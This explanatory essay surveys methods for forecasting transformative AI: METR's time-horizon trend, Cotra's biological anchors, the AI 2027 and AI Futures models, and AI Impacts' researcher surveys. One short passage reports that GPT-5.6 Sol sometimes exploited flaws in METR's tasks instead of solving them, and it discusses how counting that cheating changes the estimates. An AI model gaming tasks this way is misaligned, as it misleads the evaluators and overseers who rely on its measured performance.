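In METR's original trend, the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), a January revision with more tasks, estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November and uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

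Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to build and to time. The January set had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and the other 26 had estimated times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a result of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

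How cheating is counted can change the estimated time horizon even more. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, sometimes exploited flaws in the tasks instead of solving them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

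The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR changed its task set in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. The trend also depends on how difficulty increases with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily for longer ones. The step from 30 minutes to five hours is therefore much harder than the step from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

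METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR's January note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026) put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. By contrast, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are especially easy to check.

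Even in the original study, models did worse on messier tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that none succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. The November update tested judgement more directly by having models design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

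### From a trend to a date

To get a date, a forecaster who trusts the trend needs the present horizon, the horizon that the milestone requires and the doubling time.

years = doubling time in months × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon) ÷ 12

Suppose AI can do eight-hour tasks today and the milestone requires 2,000-hour tasks, about a year of full-time work. Those tasks are 250 times as long, so the horizon must double about eight times, which takes 2.7 years if it doubles every four months and 4.6 years if it doubles every seven. METR's latest update puts the best models at a horizon of about 40 hours, and from there the same milestone is 5.6 doublings away.

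| Horizon required | Years from 8 hours, doubling every 4 months | Years from 8 hours, every 7 months | Years from 40 hours, every 3.6 months | Years from 40 hours, every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (a working month) | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 2.7 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 3.8 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

The logarithm makes the date less sensitive to measurement errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is about 1.2 doublings, or five months at the four-month rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

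Smaller corrections would move the horizons in opposite directions. ErnestScribbler calculated that counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. METR (2026) suggested in a March note that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Neither correction would shift a forecast date by more than a few months.

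Choosing the wrong kind of task causes a larger error. If the work that matters resembles visual computer use, where the horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter, the forecast date moves about two years later, assuming horizons double every four months. Requiring 80% success would add about another ten months, because GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 2.5 doublings below its 50% horizon.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the error is larger still. At 80% success, he finds that horizons extrapolated from capability indices are 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. He also reports that the gap is growing. A constant 33-fold gap would put real work about 20 months behind the benchmark, but a growing gap means that horizons on real work double more slowly, so no fixed delay corrects the forecast. Redwood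 Research had estimated that the gap between METR's tasks and typical tasks inside AI companies was only a factor of two or three and was not growing quickly. The two estimates use different tasks and methods, so it is unsettled how much to discount benchmark horizons.

The required horizon is also a guess. A project that takes one person a year may consist of many short tasks, or it may require remembering problems from months earlier. The AI Futures Project, whose AI Futures Model is the best-known model to use METR's trend, came to doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to fully automating coding.

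### Cotra's biological anchors

Before anyone had measured time horizons, the most detailed forecasts started from compute. The best known is *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, which Ajeya Cotra finished in 2020 while at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky relied on it more than on any other method. He compared this way of forecasting to predicting when water will boil. The water looks no different at 150° Fahrenheit, but someone who knows the boiling point and the rate of heating can predict when bubbles will appear.

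Cotra's threshold was the compute needed to train a transformative model, which she estimated from biology. She assumed that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person reaches adulthood in about a billion seconds, so a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by then. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹. Her other estimates fell between these and combined the size of the brain or the genome with assumptions about how much data a neural network needs.

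She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, which gave a probability distribution for the required compute. She then projected how much compute a developer could afford. Hardware prices would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years up to a limit. From these projections she calculated the probability, for each year, that some developer could afford enough compute. Her median was about 2050.

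This model could be proved wrong, and parts of it have been. Training runs passed 10²⁴ operations within a few years without producing transformative AI, which counts against the simplest reading of the childhood anchor, though Cotra had adjusted that anchor upward and given it little weight. Her growth rates were also too low. Together they imply effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, whereas the estimates for the years up to the early 2020s imply about elevenfold. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040.

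The model's weakest step was an assumption it depended on, that a machine needs as much computation as a brain, or as evolution, to acquire the same abilities. Nobody has shown this to be true. The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, and the weights that turn them into a date are one researcher's judgement. Estimates of climate sensitivity also span a wide range, but researchers can narrow it with measurements.

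### The AI 2027 model and its critics

Later forecasters extrapolated AI abilities instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. One of the models behind it extrapolated METR's time horizon to estimate when AI could replace a company's best programmers. The model gave weight to both ordinary exponential growth and "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

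Under the second assumption, if the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. The infinite series adds up to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years, whether it starts at an hour or at a second.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous critic titotal, makes this a central objection. It argues that the curve had little justification and matched the historical data badly. METR's comparison gives some support to the second point. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which, like the AI 2027 curve, reaches infinity at a finite date. In the LessWrong thread, a commenter noted that the scenario's superexponential line reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes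 in August.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected errors in the model, but he defended the possibility of superexponential growth. He argued that an AI able to do everything a skilled person can do could handle tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. If such an AI is possible, growth must become superexponential at some point. This is a good reason to allow for it in the model, but it doesn't establish when the change would begin or how sharp it would be, and the model's dates depended on both.

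### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced its earlier work with the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI research as a loop:

1. Human programmers and AI agents together supply a certain amount of coding labour.
2. That labour, combined with the compute available for experiments, determines how many experiments researchers can run. Their "research taste", meaning their skill in choosing experiments, determines how much they learn from each.
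3. The resulting research improves the efficiency of AI software, with diminishing returns. Efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute.
4. More effective compute produces AI that can do more of the coding and has better research taste, and the loop starts again.

The forecasters supply the starting values and forecasts of compute and the number of human researchers. The program runs many times with different values and produces a range of dates for each of several milestones. The earliest is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later one, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

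The first version used METR's trend to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder requires. It put that milestone about three years later than the AI 2027 model had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates forward in April. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's new task set, added newly tested models and shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. He made this change because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, whereas the others were based on data. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his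 new rate.

In August the group added two methods to the time horizon for estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group preferred, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the uplift method takes Kokotajlo's median values: AI made programmers twice as fast, full automation would correspond to 20 times as fast, and the uplift minus 1 doubled every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of about May 2028.

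Uplift is also hard to measure, because much of the evidence comes from employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them. Anthropic's staff surveys implied that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, which would mean the excess over 1 doubled every two months. Kokotajlo deliberately used a slower doubling time of five months.

The group also said that its dates now assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, so they are projections in the sense climate scientists use.

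### The November surprise

A serious test of the model came within three months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic did not allow METR to publish. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the main finding as being that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

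Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. All the group's forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. In August, Kokotajlo had given that milestone a 50% chance before 2029. The forecasters now also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

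They based the new dates partly on extending several recent trends, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also used the old model, keeping only the simulated runs that showed a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date among those runs was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

Climate scientists use a similar filter when they keep only the versions of a model that match observed warming, but they can check against more than a century of temperatures. The AI group used one or two uncertain estimates, and the runs that matched were ones the model's builders had considered very unlikely. The group offered several hypotheses for why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

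The error was more in the speed of the loop than in the range of dates. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* reports that earlier in 2026 Kokotajlo gave an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His range always included 2027, but an interval that wide is hard to contradict. The narrower prediction about acceleration was a more useful test because it could be shown to be wrong.

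### How far the trend can replace physics

The time-horizon trend deserves some trust because it has continued through several generations of models, and METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels. Some forecasters expected it to slow by now. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January revision, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. The November figures do not show this slowdown yet.

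The time-horizon trend is more like climate science's temperature record than its energy balance. The energy balance explains why the temperature has to rise when CO2 does, and it holds in conditions nobody has yet observed. The time-horizon trend has continued because developers kept increasing compute, improving algorithms and inventing new training methods, and no equation shows what would happen to it if one of those stopped. Effective compute is the closest thing forecasters have to such an explanation, but they define it by the performance it produces, so it cannot independently explain that performance.

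The lack of a theory matters more when AI research speeds itself up. In the worked climate example for doubled CO2, each degree of warming leads to roughly another 0.6 of a degree. Because that is less than one, the total warming levels off at about 3°C. For AI, nobody knows whether the corresponding series converges. Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three links: how much research labour better AI supplies, how much extra labour helps when compute is limited, and how much progress extra research brings. He thinks METR's findings show that the first link is much stronger than he had believed and that compute is not yet a tight limit. Compute could still become a limit later.

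The forecast depends heavily on whether AI's acceleration of AI research compounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if it does, an extrapolation she calls naive. If compute becomes the limit first, progress could level off at a faster but steady rate. Climate scientists could test their estimates of feedbacks against ancient climates, but AI forecasters have only one history to work from. Their time-horizon data go back only to 2019, and the best evidence on the strength of the feedback loop comes from one company over a few months.

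## Whether the researchers who build AI are the right people to forecast it

The people who build AI systems see evidence that outsiders don't, which is a good reason to ask them for forecasts. Karnofsky objected to relying on them alone, just as he would object to leaving climate forecasts to solar or oil companies. He accepted that AI developers have part of the picture, but wrote that "forecasting is a distinct activity from innovating or building state-of-the-art systems."

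The comparison implies that building a technology and predicting its future take different skills, and that AI researchers lack some of the knowledge a forecast needs, such as how economies grow and how quickly employers adopt new tools. It also implies that developers have a stake in the answer, because investors, customers and regulators act on what they expect AI to do. These three claims don't always apply together. A professor with no ties to an AI company, for example, has little stake in the answer but may still lack the skill and the knowledge.

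The comparison also suits some forecasts better than others. An engineer at a solar company is a good person to ask what a solar panel will cost in three years, but a poor one to ask about the temperature in 2100. Predicting the abilities of next year's AI models is like predicting the panel's price. Predicting AI's effect on the world economy in 2060 is more like predicting the temperature, since most of what determines it happens outside AI companies. Transformative AI falls between the two, because developers largely control when the capability exists, but it is defined by what happens to everyone else.

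### Which kinds of work produce good forecasters

In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau compared professions where experts perform well with those where they perform badly. The first group included weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges, and the second included parole officers, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. He attributed the difference mainly to the tasks. Experts do better when similar problems recur, when they get feedback, when they can break a problem into parts, and when they judge things rather than human behaviour.

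Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) came to a similar conclusion in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, although they had started from opposing views. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as firefighters, whose quick decisions are often right. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and when the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is accurate.

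AI research meets these conditions only in part. Researchers who change a training method can often measure the effect on a model's loss within days or weeks, and they do this repeatedly. They can't learn to forecast HLMI this way, because its arrival is a single event unlike anything they have seen, and the only unambiguous feedback will be the event itself. Kahneman and Klein called expertise "fractionated" when professionals have real skill in some of their activities but not in others. An AI researcher could be an excellent judge of which experiment to run next and still have little idea what machines will do in 2050.

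Climate scientists get no quick feedback on their forecasts for 2100 either, but they rely on tested models instead of intuition. An AI researcher with a well-tested model could do the same, but surveys of AI researchers mostly collect unaided judgement. The largest of these surveys takes about 15 minutes to complete, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Only 10.3% of its respondents in 2023 said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

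Karnofsky thought that forecasting transformative AI is more like predicting who will win an election than doing academic political science, and more like trading in financial markets than doing academic economics. Political scientists and economists mainly try to explain how something works, while a forecaster has to commit to a number. These comparisons support his point about skill, but they make the task look easier than it is, because election forecasters get a result every few years and traders get one every day, so both can find out whether their methods work.

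### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. It published the 2024 results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title adds "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

The surveyors invite people who have recently published at leading AI venues. They began with two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and added three more conferences and a journal in 2023. That year they wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. The sample therefore consists of published researchers from universities and companies, most of whom don't speak for an AI developer.

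Anyone who gets a question about dates gives three answers. Half the respondents see fixed probabilities and say how many years it will take until the chance of a milestone reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half see fixed years and give the chance that the milestone will arrive within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues combined all the answers to get these dates:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
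|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT. The larger pool of respondents does not explain the change, since researchers from the four new venues had much the same opinions as those from the original two.

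The nearer forecasts changed much less. The two surveys shared 32 questions about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or assembling Lego from instructions. The expected dates for these moved one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. Faster progress would explain some of this difference, because it brings a distant date forward by more years than a near one. But the expected wait for HLMI shrank by about a third, from 37 years to 24, while the task dates, most of them less than ten years away, moved by an average of only one year. Many respondents may have based the HLMI date on a general impression of how fast AI was moving, without working it out from the steps in between.

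Researchers have also moved their dates later. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that people who had answered the 2016 survey moved their combined date for HLMI from 2062 to 2076 when they were surveyed again in 2019. Changing a forecast after a surprise is reasonable, but these dates moved more than a decade later and then more than a decade earlier within seven years, so a reader in any of those years had little reason to rely on the current figure.

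A larger sample does not help with this. The margin of error was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues point out that this reflects the larger number of respondents, not greater agreement among them.

### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

The gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation of labour is not a product of the statistics, because it already appears in the raw answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the medians:

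| What AI Impacts asked | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The surveyors assigned the questions at random, so the gap doesn't come from asking different kinds of people, either. The HLMI question had 1,714 respondents, and the full automation question had 774.

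The order of the questions may matter more than the differences in wording. Before estimating when all occupations would be fully automated, people gave dates for specific jobs and for an occupation they had to think of themselves, one that would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had the hardest case they could think of in mind when they answered. People asked about HLMI did not go through these steps first, and may have pictured one very capable machine.

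Nobody has shown that this explains the gap, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what does. The gap has exceeded sixty years in all three surveys for which they give figures. An experiment could test the explanation by asking the same questions about jobs before the HLMI question.

Forecasts also depend heavily on whether the question fixes the years or the probabilities. People who saw fixed probabilities expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years, while people who saw fixed years expected it in 34. Both groups had the same definition of HLMI and the same information about AI. The same difference appears in answers about retail salespeople. In the fixed-years version, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace them by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities version, about 85% of respondents expected that 50% chance to come by then.

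These effects support the claim that researchers lack forecasting skill, at least for distant dates. A forecaster working from a model would get the same distribution however the question was worded. The surveyed researchers seem to have formed their estimates while answering, and the medians in the table are all round numbers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports even rounder medians for full automation in 2016, at 50, 100 and 200 years.

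### How the method of combining answers moves the date

The 2047 date depends on two statistical steps, and no respondent gave it directly. Adamczewski repeated the analysis of the 2023 survey to see how much each step affects the date.

The first step turns each person's three answers into a curve that gives a probability for every year. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with only two adjustable parameters, which can't always match three answers. Some of the fits are poor. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski tried more flexible curves that pass through all three answers. This removed the errors for individuals but hardly changed the combined result.

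The second step is to combine the curves, and the result depends heavily on the method. Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. They could instead have taken the median, which is the middle probability when all the answers are in order. The two differ most when a minority holds a strong view. For instance, when respondents were asked for the chance of full automation within 20 years, the median answer was 2%, but the mean was 12.3% because some people gave much higher figures.

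Averaging the years would be worse. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation is about 784,000 years, because a few people entered enormous numbers. Many statisticians recommend another method, taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and this method gives about 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to about 5%, while this method gives about 1%. The method doesn't work on the survey data because many of the fitted curves give probabilities so close to 0% or 100% that a single one would determine the result.

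In his preferred analysis, Adamczewski combines the answers on HLMI and full automation and takes the median. He compares the result with his own calculation using the original method, which gives 2110 for full automation, close to the published 2116.

| Questions used | How the answers are combined | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
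| Full automation of labour | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey can support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2110. Adamczewski does not present 2073 as the correct one. He is moderately confident that combining the two questions is an improvement, but has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He recommends giving the 20% and 80% dates instead of a single year. He also found evidence that people report the HLMI result much more often than the later date for full automation.

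The combined date also hides how much the researchers disagree. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, one large group put the chance near zero and another put it near certainty, so a date in the middle represents neither group.

When climate models disagreed about climate sensitivity, the IPCC could turn to evidence from outside the models. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, has no independent evidence about the date that it could use to decide which respondents to believe.

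### The mathematics forecast

Some milestones in the surveys can also arrive soon enough to test the researchers' forecasts. In the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054, almost thirty years away (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that solves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

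The error is slightly larger than the dates suggest, because in these surveys a task becomes "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could make AI do it within a year if it chose to. A problem that AI solved in September 2026 may therefore have met the definition in 2025. Todd notes that AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

A median of 2054 is compatible with some chance of success by 2026, and a single outcome can't establish whether a group is well calibrated. But this case is stronger evidence against the researchers' forecasting skill than most, because their other handicaps hardly apply. The question was about what AI could do and required no view about adoption or economic growth. It did require some idea of how hard the mathematics was, which many AI researchers may not have had.

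Other people did little better. Todd, a writer on AI who expected faster progress than most forecasters, gave a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. He had expected a wider gap between AI answering hard questions with known solutions and AI having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, did predict the breakthrough in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Across a wider set of forecasts, Todd found that AI experts underestimated the pace of progress but did better than superforecasters.

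### Whether experts have always been wrong about AI

AI's history of overpromising, which people often cite as a reason to distrust AI researchers' forecasts, is less damning than its reputation suggests. Karnofsky cites a review of past forecasts which found that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how much hype the best-known predictions of that period contained. The mathematics forecast also predicted too little progress, not too much.

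Critics most often cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which collected 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, and both groups' predictions resembled older ones that had already failed. Many of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made.

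Armstrong and Sotala's data are too limited to show that experts predict AI no better than anyone else, although they are often cited as evidence of this. Most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived in 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could compare what the groups expected but could not score most of the predictions. Two people can give the same date for different reasons and both be right. The predictions were also spread over six decades, used different definitions of AI, and came from people who had chosen to publish a date and may be unlike other researchers.

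AI Impacts' method avoids the last two problems, since it gives everyone a definition and asks people who might never have volunteered a forecast. But in the version with fixed probabilities, the typical respondent in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, which is inside the range that Armstrong and Sotala had noticed. That could be a coincidence, or people may tend to say 20 years when they think something is coming but can't see how.

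### What the surveyors say in their defence

Critics have also questioned whether the respondents represent AI researchers as a whole. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract people optimistic about the field's potential. Others suspect the opposite bias. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes him as saying that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) already existed.

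AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is low compared with the median of 26% in one analysis of 199 surveys, but that the same analysis suggests about 10% is normal when surveyors contact more than 20,000 people. It also notes that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people who worry about AI had no obvious reason to respond more often. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, both for respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines and for the whole group.

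The surveyors also compared researchers who responded with those who didn't. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers contacted, so this could not change the results much. Researchers with first degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and tended to expect HLMI earlier, so a representative sample might have given a somewhat earlier date.

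These replies are convincing on whether the sample is representative. The survey probably does record what published AI researchers think, or at least what they say when asked. But their answers are still guesses, and most of the criticisms that matter for forecasting would remain even if every researcher in the world had responded.

AI Impacts largely agrees. It sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It still argues for collecting them, because officials deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully have to act on some view of its future benefits and harms, whether or not they admit it. If no trustworthy model exists, the combined guesses of many fairly well-informed people may be better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. The surveys also corrected the false belief that nobody who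 works in AI is worried about it. The researchers' opinions don't have to be accurate for that purpose, because the surveys only need to show what researchers think.

### What AI researchers know and what they don't

AI researchers have an advantage over outsiders on questions close to their own work. They know which methods are improving, which results other laboratories have failed to reproduce and which problems nobody has made progress on. Grace and colleagues say that this familiarity puts researchers in a good position to make educated guesses, but that they may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's course.

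The researchers' advantage shrinks as the forecast moves away from the laboratory. In 2023, AI Impacts asked them about the argument that once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported a wide spread of opinion on a similar question asked in 2016, with 29% of researchers calling the argument likely or quite likely to be correct and 50% calling it unlikely or quite unlikely.

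An AI researcher can say something useful about whether AI could do research in medicine, energy or manufacturing. But progress in those fields also depends on how much it has to wait for laboratory experiments, factories and official approval. Growth economists and historians of technology have studied those limits, which AI researchers don't learn about by training models.

The researchers' survey forecasts for particular jobs show a similar pattern. Between 2016 and 2023, their expected dates for automating surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople moved later, while their date for automating AI researchers, the job they know firsthand, moved earlier. This doesn't prove that they were right about their own job and wrong about the others, but AI researchers have no particular insight into a surgeon's daily work.

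Charney's group avoided this problem by leaving the question of future fossil fuel use to others, and later climate researchers relied on the people who build emissions scenarios to address it. A survey that asks AI researchers when full automation will arrive requires each respondent to judge every part of the question alone.

AI researchers also disagree among themselves. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about when this automation would happen, and those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

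Inside knowledge could explain that division, since company researchers use models before anyone else and know how much of their own work those models already do. Self-interest could also explain it, since their employers' value depends on rapid progress. Or they may have joined because they already expected rapid progress. Twenty-five interviews can't separate these explanations. A year later, METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which gives the company researchers' view some support, but the measured speed-up was about twofold, far short of an explosion.

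### How much the stake matters

Karnofsky's comparison included both solar and oil companies, and he added that the choice between them depended on "how you look at it". A solar company benefits when people expect severe climate change, and an oil company benefits when they don't. An AI company can both gain and lose when people expect its systems to become very powerful soon, because that expectation attracts investment but may also lead governments to restrict the company. A reader therefore can't tell from a company's stake alone whether to move its forecast dates later or earlier.

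The size of the correction is also uncertain. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while nearly everyone else had been too pessimistic about the speed of progress. Dismissing the companies' forecasts as salesmanship would have made someone less accurate. But 18 months is a short period, and progress was unusually fast, so anyone who habitually predicted rapid advances would have looked good.

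AI companies' stake in the technology harms forecasting more through what they choose to publish than through their chief executives' predictions. Outsiders can discount those predictions, but they cannot correct for evidence they never see. For example, the AI Futures Project's November revision relied on METR's summary of internal evidence from Anthropic, most of which outside forecasters could not check. Anthropic said that publishing the rest could help other developers move faster, which may well be true.

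## How forecasts of AI have scored

Nobody can yet score a forecast of transformative AI, but forecasters have also made numerical predictions about smaller steps towards it, such as benchmark results and company revenues. Enough of those outcomes have become known since 2022 to compare AI experts with people who know less about AI but have a record of accurate forecasting.

### The 2022 tournament

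From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asking 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither had changed the other's mind much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

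By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile among participants.

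On AI both groups did badly, and the superforecasters did worse. Four of the questions concerned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). These are the probabilities each group gave to what happened:

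| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

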